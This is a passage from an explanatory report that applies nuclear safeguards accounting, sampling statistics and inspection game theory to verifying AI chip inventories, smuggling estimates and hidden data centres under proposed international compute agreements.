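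This can greatly reduce the measurement needed. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 cans are in a vault that the inspectors have already checked and sealed. At the next visit they examine the seal, review the pictures and sample only the 100 cans still in use. That takes 32 quick tests instead of 313 and eight accurate measurements instead of 73. The standard deviation of D falls from 5.2 to about 0.6 kg, because the neutron counter's bias now applies to only a tenth of the stock.

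However, a seal only preserves what the first measurement established. If the operator took 8 g from every can before the inspectors sealed the vault, and the inspectors failed to notice, an intact seal will not reveal the loss later.

Seals and cameras can also fail by accident, as when a forklift catches a seal or a power cut stops a camera. Inspectors cannot tell from a broken seal whether anyone took anything, so they have to treat everything behind it as unchecked. If the only seal on the vault door fails, they have to sample from all 1,000 cans again. If each can were sealed separately, a broken seal would leave only one can unchecked, but the inspectors would have 900 seals to examine.

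Using two devices that work in different ways is often cheaper. If a seal and a camera each fail in 2 per cent of inspection periods, and their failures are independent, both fail in one period in 2,500. Joint failures would be more common if a fire or a determined operator could disable both at once.

It is much harder to estimate how often a skilled adversary could defeat a seal without leaving traces. The IAEA's manual leaves containment and surveillance out of its calculations of detection probability. Inspectors can partly protect themselves by remeasuring a few sealed cans anyway. If eight of the 900 cans in the vault were empty, 25 quick tests would have a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one.

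After a gap in monitoring, inspectors can remeasure a stock to restore their knowledge of it, but they cannot always establish what happened during the gap. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the country's production and stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can count the centrifuges they are shown, but they cannot determine from that count how many the workshops made in the meantime.

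### Inspection as a game

An operator who wants to hide a violation can manipulate the data that inspectors test, whereas in an ordinary statistical test nobody is trying to influence the result. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore treats the choice of test as a game between the inspector and the operator, in which each has to allow for what the other might do. Avenhaus and the physicist Morton Canty developed much of this theory for nuclear safeguards.

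An inspector might have time to visit only one of two stores each month. If 8 kg were missing, a visit would reveal it with a probability of 90 per cent in store A, but only 60 per cent in store B, where the material is harder to measure. If the inspector always visits A, the diverter will steal from B and never be caught. The best plan is to choose at random, visiting A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent, even though inspections work less well at B. The chance of catching the diverter is then 36 per cent in either store, so he gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

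The same reasoning determines how to divide a sample among strata. The diverter looks for the stratum where taking a kilogram is least likely to be detected, so inspectors should make the chance of detection per kilogram about equal in all of them. This means checking a larger share of the items that hold more material. At the uranium plant, inspectors would check about 4 per cent of the 20 kg items and 1 per cent of the 5 kg ones. They would sample 479 of the 12,000 items of 20 kg, compared with 470 under the simple formula. The IAEA's manual concludes that the two methods are equivalent for practical purposes, which is reassuring because the simple formula came from a different argument.

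*Game-Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* applies the theory to a sequence of balances and splits the problem into two games. In the first, the operator chooses how to spread a diversion of fixed size over time, and the inspector chooses a test. One player's gain is the other's loss, and the inspector's best test is again the running total of MUF. The second game determines how likely the operator is to divert and how many false alarms the inspector should accept. The players' interests partly coincide in this game because a false alarm hurts both. The analysis also covers a version in which early detection matters and the operator can abandon the theft if an interim MUF looks dangerously high.

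Whether a state diverts at all depends on what it expects to gain or lose. If an undetected diversion is worth G to the state, getting caught costs it L, and the detection probability is p, it will be deterred when

p > G / (G + L)

If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from success, a detection probability just above 20 per cent is enough to deter cheating. If the loss and gain are equal, the probability has to exceed 50 per cent, and if the gain is nine times the loss, it has to exceed 90 per cent. Inspectors commonly use these three levels. But nobody can measure what a bomb is worth to a government, so game theory is a much firmer guide to where to inspect than to how much.

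Inspectors also have a reason to announce the level of inspection in advance. An inspector who was sure that a state was honest would be tempted to save the expense of inspecting, which would give the state an incentive to cheat. A credible public commitment to a high enough detection probability avoids this problem, and game theorists call this inspector leadership. Inspectors can publish how many cans they will check, as long as they keep secret which ones.

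These results hold only for the diversion routes in the model. The manual's calculations assume that the diverter can remove material and falsify the records of anything the inspectors can reach, but cannot defeat a seal or borrow full cans from another store on the day of the inspection. The manual acknowledges that a real diverter is not bound by these limits, and recommends further checks, such as comparing one plant's shipping records with the next plant's receipt records.

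## Counting AI chips at declared sites

AI chips have serial numbers, so inspectors can account for them as individual items. The number of chips at a data centre should therefore match the records exactly, and even one missing chip needs an explanation.

For a site with about 100,000 chips, the balance for one quarter might look like this:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening count | 100,000 |
| Deliveries | + 8,000 |
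| Transfers to other declared sites | − 2,500 |
| Failed chips destroyed under supervision | − 90 |
| Book count | 105,410 |
| Closing count | 105,398 |
| Missing | 12 |

In this example, about 110 chips failed during the quarter. That matches the replacement rate of roughly 0.45 per cent a year that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites from an American supercomputing centre. The rate is only a rough guide because the centre had just 1,056 chips and replaced about five a year. The closing count includes the 20 failed chips that are in a storeroom and not yet destroyed. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip would have to be counted as a working one until the international authority had certified its destruction.

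Staff can also use the serial numbers to identify the 12 missing chips and look up the rack where each one should be and when it was last recorded there, which they could not do for 12 g of missing plutonium.

Inspectors should compare the lists of serial numbers as well as the totals. If an operator replaced 1,000 H100s with 1,000 older chips, the count would still match the declared total, even though the site had lost most of the computing capacity the H100s provided.

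### The register

Closing a balance requires knowing which chips should be at the site. Shavit (2023) made an early proposal for a list of chips and their owners in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. Governments would follow each chip from the factory to its final owner and enter its identifier in a directory of owners, who would then report resales and damage. If a chip disappeared on the way, its most recent holder would be responsible. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the directory and ask the owners to produce those chips. Shavit also wants the chips to keep logs that would let inspectors check whether a chip had been used in a forbidden training run.

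Scher and colleagues draft treaty language for the idea. Each state would register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the agreement entering into force. The register would give the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and describe how they are connected. Each state would update its register at least every 90 days.

Christina Krawec is less hopeful about getting such a list. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's verification tools with possible equivalents for AI. One of these tools is the physical inventory listing, an itemised report of all the nuclear material in a balance area. Her equivalent is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" that would cover AI chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. She finds the idea sound but rates its feasibility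 as low, because it needs a central body with the power to make companies report. By contrast, she rates a public database of AI news and documents as highly feasible, since researchers could build one without anyone's permission.

Her objection is about institutions rather than counting, and national governments may be able to get around part of it. The IAEA also works from national accounts. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the United States already requires data centres with a special export authorisation to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A treaty body could start from such national registers, though it would still need the right to check them.

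### How many chips to check

Suppose states have declared 20 million chips, and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that is missing. The table shows how many chips they would need to check, calculated with the same formula as for cans of plutonium. The last column shows how long the missing chips would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, the strictest of the proposed limits on training, if they were H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

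| Missing chips | Random checks needed | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,600 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 46,000 | 29 days |
| 100 | 455,000 | 10 months |
| 16 | 2.7 million | 5 years |

Inspectors can detect a large diversion by checking only 4,600 chips, or about one in every 4,300. To detect that 16 chips are missing, they would have to check more than an eighth of the world's stock.

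A state could try to hide a large diversion by taking 50 chips from each of 200 companies. If each company owned 100,000 chips, inspectors would check about 23 at each and have only a 1 per cent chance of finding a missing chip at any one company. Their chance of finding at least one across all 200 companies would still be 90 per cent. Shavit therefore recommends treating all owners as one large owner.

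Clerical mistakes are a bigger problem. If technicians had moved one chip in a thousand without updating the register, a sample of 4,600 would include four or five of these on average, and inspectors would almost certainly find a discrepancy even if nobody had diverted anything. The 10,000 stolen chips would add only two or three more discrepancies. Even though counting may have no measurement error, mistakes in the records can still cause false alarms, so the main test for inspectors is whether the owner can quickly produce each missing chip.

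In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker of Stanford University estimates that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. His formula is

chips examined per year = F × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

where p is the detection probability, M the number of chips a violation needs, N the total number of chips, and F the number of rounds of checks a year. He assumes a detection probability of 90 per cent, one round a year, 2.5 billion chips in the world, and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. With 100,000 chips the formula gives 57,600, and with 10,000 it gives 576,000, so his range is correct apart from rounding. For comparison, he estimates that the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items a year.

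These figures are numbers of chips, and one site visit can cover many of them. Baker counts between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, while the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020.

His figure of 2.5 billion chips is deliberately high. With 20 million chips, the same formula gives only 460 to 4,600 checks a year. But one round of checks a year is far too few to enforce a strict limit. In a year, 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 100 times what Scher and colleagues would allow for a training run.

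### A timeliness goal for chips

For chips, the equivalent of plutonium's conversion time is how long the missing ones would need to finish a prohibited training run:

days needed = FLOP limit ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per chip per day)

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so at 40 per cent utilisation it performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day. Reaching 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, which could be 10,000 chips running for three days or 80 chips running for a year.

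A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, however long a state takes to use it. For chips, the quantity falls as the time between inspections grows, because fewer chips are needed to finish the training run. The table shows what a 90 per cent chance of detection in each inspection round would require.

| Time between rounds | Missing H100s that could finish a run | Checks per round | Checks per year |
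|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 9,750 | 4,700 | 574,000 |
| 30 days | 975 | 47,000 | 574,000 |
| 90 days | 325 | 141,000 | 572,000 |
| 1 year | 80 | 566,000 | 566,000 |

The yearly total hardly changes. A cheat who takes longer over a training run can use fewer chips, which are harder to find in any one round, but he has to keep them hidden for longer. Shavit found the same pattern in his scheme, where spreading a run over a longer period raises the chance of escaping detection by less than 5 per cent.

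The number of checks depends heavily on the FLOP limit. Inspectors would need to make about 57,000 checks a year for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but only about 570 for 10^27. Sampling would be almost trivial at the highest limits in the current proposals, while the lowest would require about 570,000 checks a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so that would take about 570 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

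His own estimate is 232 inspectors, for a limit of about 10^25 FLOP and 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100. His formula resembles Baker's, but the inspectors are looking for chips that took part in a forbidden run, including ones that never left their racks. If a run of T days needs K of the C chips in the world, and inspectors make one round every M days, then

checks per round = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q × K/C) × M/T

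Here q is the chance that a chip used in the run has logged evidence of it since the last round. Each chip would log its memory contents at random moments, about once every ten days, so q is 95 per cent over a 30-day round. With these figures the formula does give about 232,000 checks a year. Shavit's assumption that chips run at full speed is cautious, because a run at a more realistic speed would need more chips and be easier to find.

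Three days is a pessimistic goal for 10,000 missing chips because it leaves out the time needed to move and install them. That would probably take weeks, even if a secret building were ready, since the chips would fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each and draw 7 megawatts before any cooling. The goal is also optimistic, because it assumes slower computation than Scher and colleagues do. With their assumptions of 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format in which the H100 is twice as fast, 10,000 chips would need only 28 hours.

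Neither figure fits well with a register that states update every 90 days. Chips that disappeared the day after an update could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP before the next one. The draft agreement therefore also provides for continuous monitoring at declared sites, which may include resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras.

Inspectors could check some chips without travelling to them. Avellar and Grunewald, who write about American export controls, suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Under an international agreement, a neutral site would make more sense, and Shavit had already suggested one for owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres. Avellar and Grunewald expect the requests to add little to the normal replacement of failed chips. This is true of 4,600 requests a year, since about 90,000 of 20 million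 chips would fail anyway, but 570,000 requests would be more than six times the number of failures.

### Copied serial numbers and tampered chips

These calculations assume that an inspector who asks to see a missing chip will notice that it is missing. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, stood in for equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

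An inspector who only reads stickers cannot detect a good copy, however many he reads. If his test recognises half of the dummies, he needs about 9,200 checks, twice the 4,600 he would need if it recognised all of them.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend reading serial numbers as a first screen and then switching the chip on for a cryptographic test called attestation. Recent AI chips contain a secret key, and a chip can prove its identity by using the key to sign a random message from the inspector. A dummy cannot sign the message, and a weaker chip with a false sticker would sign with the wrong key.

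Inspectors would also need a trustworthy list of genuine chips. The blogger nacicankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, very probably has a record of every AI chip it has produced, with at least one unique identifier for each. Inspectors could use such a record to detect an invented serial number, but not one copied from a real chip running at a secret site, because the copied number would appear only once in the register.

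A determined government might extract a chip's key or alter its built-in software, or firmware. Shavit accepts that nobody can fully prevent this when the owner has unlimited physical access. He relies on inspectors finding the damage afterwards, since most such attacks leave physical marks that are very hard to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Looking for these marks slows each check, and it does not help if someone altered the design before the chip left the factory. To address that problem, he suggests open-source security components that every government can examine.

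Remote video inspection is cheaper but easier to fool, because software can now generate a convincing video of a server room in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the inspector direct the camera and make unpredictable requests, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

### Chips that move during an inspection

An operator with two sites might keep a reserve of 1,000 chips and drive it to whichever site the inspectors are visiting, which would defeat a simple count. Inspectors could catch this by asking to see chips with particular serial numbers, because the borrowed chips would have the wrong ones unless the operator had also copied the numbers.

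Within a single site, staff could move chips from a room inspectors have not yet checked to one they have finished. Baker proposes posting inspectors at the exits of rooms and of the building to check whatever leaves, with cameras as backup. He would also require sites to hold chips for a minimum time between receiving them and shipping them out, so that an operator could not explain a missing chip by claiming it had left that morning.

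Baker also wants inspectors to look for extra chips, which an operator might put in a declared server room, an office or a hidden room. Inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms, use equipment that detects chips elsewhere, and compare the building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. He concludes that the system would be highly reliable, with at least five layers of detection for chips at undeclared locations and three for tampering. The number of layers may make the system seem more reliable than it is, since the same corrupt site manager could supply convincing dummy chips and tell installers where to put the cameras.

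### Scrap and transit

If chips last about five years, owners of 20 million chips will retire 4 million a year. A diverter could report 10,000 working chips as scrap and keep them, which would raise the year's reported scrap by only 0.25 per cent. Scher and colleagues would therefore forbid owners to destroy chips without oversight or to resell the parts without permission.

Supervisors who watch chips being crushed also need to know that the chips are real. If 10,000 of the 4 million were dummies, testing about 920 at random before crushing would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. This test may not be able to verify the identity of chips that no longer work.

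As an alternative, Baker suggests storing old chips under guard until they are unusable or obsolete. That could take a long time under a fixed FLOP limit, because a chip that is far too slow for a frontier AI company can still contribute to a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

New chips are vulnerable in transit to their owners. If 4 million arrive each year and each spends two weeks in transit, about 150,000 are in transit at any time, or 15 times the 10,000 in the example. In the draft agreement of Scher and colleagues, states give 14 days' notice of every transfer, the technical body has to approve it, and inspectors may watch. Baker proposes cameras and GPS devices for the vehicles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that firms document every transfer and storage step along the supply chain, with inventory audits at the chip factories.

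The serial numbers on the sender's list should match those on the receiver's, so the shipper-receiver difference should be zero.

### Location checks in late 2026

A remote check can cover every chip instead of a sample. A server at a known location sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 500 km away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the message may have taken a detour.

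Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They write that an owner can cheat by routing messages indirectly to obscure where a chip is, using a fast private line to make a distant chip seem closer than it would over ordinary connections, or taking control of one of the servers. The method also cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip must be switched on and connected to be located.

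Even so, an automated system could remotely query all 20 million chips every day and list any that did not respond, whereas finding 16 missing chips among them by physical inspection takes 2.7 million checks. Inspectors would then use physical samples mainly to check whether the responses came from real chips. If a government had stolen the keys of 10,000 chips and was using a computer to respond for them, 4,600 physical checks would probably reveal it, but they would almost certainly miss the deception if it involved only 16 chips.

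Developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia now uses the principle commercially. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but 100,000 is only one in 200 of the 20 million chips in the example.

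The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would make the US Commerce Department require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Senators were then considering the act and two other chip security bills for the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

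The committee's version might not lead to location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" on-site audits instead, and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose any requirement. She objects that audits must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise owners can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. An owner who knew the date of a count in advance would also have time to bring borrowed chips back.

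The bill covers only chips that leave the United States. An agreement with China would also have to cover chips that stay in the United States and chips made by Chinese companies such as Huawei. Beijing would be unlikely to accept location reports from Nvidia's servers, and Washington would likewise object to Huawei's. Each government would probably want its own servers near the other's data centres, and its own inspectors to open some of the racks.

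## Finding whether all the world's AI chips were declared

Random checks can only reveal that a chip is missing if it was declared. If a government declares 20 million chips but never declares another 10,000, inspectors could check all 20 million and find every one in its rack without detecting the other 10,000.

To test whether a list is complete, inspectors need evidence that doesn't come from the list. They can work out how many chips the world has made and subtract the ones whose owners they know, or they can search for the buildings where undeclared chips are running. In the early 1990s the IAEA had to do a similar calculation for uranium in South Africa.

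### South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material that October. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. The inventory included the highly enriched uranium from the bombs, but the government did not reveal where that uranium had come from until March 1993. Governments in the IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete. Inspectors could not do this by weighing the stored uranium, so they had to work out how much the country had ever produced.

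All the highly enriched uranium came from one pilot plant near Pretoria, which closed in February 1990. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one called the tails. Apart from losses, the uranium-235 that goes in has to come out in one or the other:

uranium-235 in the enriched product = uranium-235 in the feed − uranium-235 in the tails

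The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the records its team used, which included the accounts, registers of feed and product, transfers between plants, logs of which parts of the plant were running, and electricity consumption from 1980. The safeguards rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. The team checked a random selection for consistency and studied the periods when production had fluctuated. The operating records agreed with one another and with the declared production, but the uranium-235 balance did not close, either at the pilot plant or at a larger one that made low-enriched uranium.

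The tails were the weak point because the managers thought them nearly worthless and had never measured them carefully. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, calculated how much uncertainty this added to the balance. The pilot plant had produced about 370 tonnes of tails with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456 per cent. The standard deviation of that average was 0.071 percentage points, or about 263 kg of uranium-235. South African officials said that twice this uncertainty, 526 kg, was more than five times the actual discrepancy. From this, Cochran inferred a discrepancy of 88 to 105 kg.

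A gap that size is about four significant quantities but only 0.4 standard deviations. If the tails contained 0.48 per cent uranium-235 instead of 0.456, nothing was missing. With a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent, the balance had only a 6 per cent chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. Cochran estimated that the plant had made highly enriched uranium containing about 758 kg of uranium-235. If all of it had disappeared, the balance would still have had an 11 per cent chance of not detecting the loss.

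The inspectors therefore also estimated what the plant could have made. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one inspector recalls reconstructing 15 years of operations with hand calculators. He says he did not know the declared figure until he had given his own. The team also sent samples of the records to the FBI and other agencies, which dated the paper and ink to rule out a recent forgery.

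The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. Further explanations from South Africa had also substantially reduced the gap in the pilot plant's balance. The gap at the larger plant was still unresolved, and the agency had given it lower priority. Albright's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) reports that later measurements of thousands of waste drums slightly raised the declared stock.

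This took 22 inspection missions and a government that wanted the inspectors to succeed. Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, describes a standing invitation to visit "anywhere, any time, any place – within reason". Even so, the CIA's director, James Woolsey, said in February 1993 that there were "some concerns about the accuracy of South Africa's declaration", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*.

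The inspectors also missed a former bomb factory about 15 km from the enrichment site. In September 1992 they reported no evidence that the list of facilities was incomplete. Six months later the government disclosed the factory, which was not among the places the team had listed. South Africa had removed all the uranium before the safeguards agreement took effect, so it had not broken the rules. One inspector told PNNL that the quantity of highly enriched uranium had already revealed the weapons programme, because the country's research reactor could not have needed so much. But the accounts did not show where the programme's facilities were.

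### The world's chips as one balance

The same calculation for chips would be

undeclared chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips in declared hands

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Its database of chip sales passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The total that Koopmanschap and Barten used in July was 20.2 million, which breaks down like this:

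| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sold since 2022 | 20.2 million |
| Attributed to named companies | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to buyers in China | 1.1 million |
| Other owners | 3.4 million |

The number of physical chips is smaller, because a newer chip counts as more than one H100. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total, and Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips and national laboratories as "other owners". Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the chips that the named companies don't own, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

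The limit is less reliable than it looks, because nobody has counted the 15.7 million. According to its *Methodology* for the ownership figures, Epoch AI starts from total sales and divides them among owners, relying mainly on Nvidia's statements about its largest customers' share of revenue, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It assigns the remainder to "Other". The totals therefore always balance, as they would for a plant operator who copied the closing stock from the books instead of measuring it. If one of the named companies had quietly passed on 50,000 chips, Epoch would still list it as their owner.

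The sales total is itself an estimate. Epoch AI's sales *Methodology* takes the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter, splits it among chip models and divides by an average price. The revenue is known quite precisely, but the price is not. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. A wrong price is a systematic error, so collecting more quarters of revenue would not average it out.

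Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Since a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, the model was short by roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents overall, if Huang's round numbers are right. That is a good result for outsiders working from financial reports, but the shortfall is 85 times the 10,000 chips that could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in three days.

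If errors are normal, the width of Epoch's published 90 per cent range is about the smallest hidden stock that a balance could detect with 95 per cent probability. This is because the range is 3.29 standard deviations wide, the same multiple used in the rule for the smallest detectable loss. Epoch's range for the chips Google designs for itself is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so a hidden stock would have to reach about 1.4 million H100-equivalents before a balance of those chips could reliably detect it.

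Chips in transit make this harder. Epoch counts a chip as sold when it reaches the first buyer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chip may take months to reach a data centre and start operating. Assuming a three-month delay, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating. The other 4 million resemble the holdup in a plutonium plant.

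Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 15 April its researchers found they had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, because they had not subtracted them from the "Other" category. This had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5 per cent. An inspector who relied on the old total would have looked for chips that did not exist. The mistake was especially serious because a hidden stock would also show up in "Other".

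### How many chips reached China illegally

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been evading the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total computing capacity for AI.

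Epoch's researchers approached the figure from both ends of the smuggling route:

| Method | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion: chips leaving legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale: chips on sale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

To estimate diversion, they collected indictments and press investigations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The last step affects the estimate most. They assume that investigators have uncovered between 10 and 80 per cent of the total, with 25 per cent as the middle value, which they base partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the known chips really reached China, the total would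 be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent.

Epoch estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. In 2024 journalists found roughly 70 to 100 distributors, but the volumes were much less certain, and the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per seller. Epoch then added a share for chips that buyers import without a dealer.

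The two methods are separate in principle, since every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then find a buyer, but they share some evidence. Five of the cases appear in both lists, and the servers in a 2025 *Financial Times* investigation of the Chinese market may include some from the Super Micro case. Averaging the two results narrows the range, but by too much if the same errors affect both. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk are similar but provide little independent confirmation, because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figures and Epoch borrowed from its model of resale.

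The combined range is 1.31 million H100-equivalents wide, or 131 times a limit of 10,000 chips. If 660,000 really were smuggled, and China joined an agreement and declared 400,000 of them, the declaration would fall well inside Epoch's range and inspectors would have no statistical grounds to challenge it. The undeclared 260,000 would be enough for 26 clusters of 10,000.

Investigators can document far fewer chips individually. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found trade records of 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, roughly the price of 500 H100s. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

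### Megaspeed and the trade statistics

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 per cent of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. Megaspeed is a cloud company based in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of the imports.

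Smuggling is only one possible explanation. Some of the chips may have been in boxes, with an assembler, or at a site Nvidia had not yet catalogued. Megaspeed may have sold some legally or sent faulty servers back. Customs data can count a server twice if it leaves for repair and returns.

A difference in what counts as a chip could also produce the whole gap. A Blackwell chip consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, and Huang has sometimes counted each piece as a separate chip. Suppose Megaspeed had 36,000 Hoppers and 50,000 Blackwells. Counting packages would give 86,000 chips, and counting pieces of silicon would give 136,000. There is no evidence that the counts differed in this way.

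Epoch's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing, because the evidence comes from press reports rather than an indictment. C4ADS found that the company's ownership is opaque and may have links to China, which is a reason to investigate but does not show where any chips are. An inspector could identify any missing chips by comparing the serial numbers on the import invoices with the catalogue.

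Customs statistics allow a similar comparison for whole countries, because one country's exports should appear as its partner's imports. If China recorded $3.8 billion of servers imported from Malaysia in a year, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, the difference would be $3.2 billion. That would be equivalent to around 90,000 chips at about $35,000 each, a typical price for an H100 in a complete server.

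Mismatches between countries' trade statistics are common and often innocent. Customs offices tend to record imports by the country that made the goods and exports by the next known destination. If a dealer in Hong Kong buys a server made in Malaysia and sells it to Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. One country may also classify the machine as a server and the other as computer parts. Trade figures for servers also include many machines that contain no AI chips.

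Smuggling through Hong Kong would leave the same gap as legal trade, so the gap alone can't show whether chips were smuggled. To learn more, investigators would need individual shipping records with chip models and serial numbers.

### Looking for hidden data centres

If inspectors cannot find undeclared chips in the accounts, they could look for the buildings that house them. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but the cooling towers or large chillers would look odd on a building that small. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

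A site with 1,000 H100s is much harder to recognise. It can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and satellite images would show nothing unusual.

The main evidence for putting the boundary at 10 megawatts comes from a test of a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

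Electricity records have a similar limit. Unlike most offices, data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and Bitcoin mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could plausibly examine them one at a time. Above 0.1 megawatts, about what a 100-chip site uses, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

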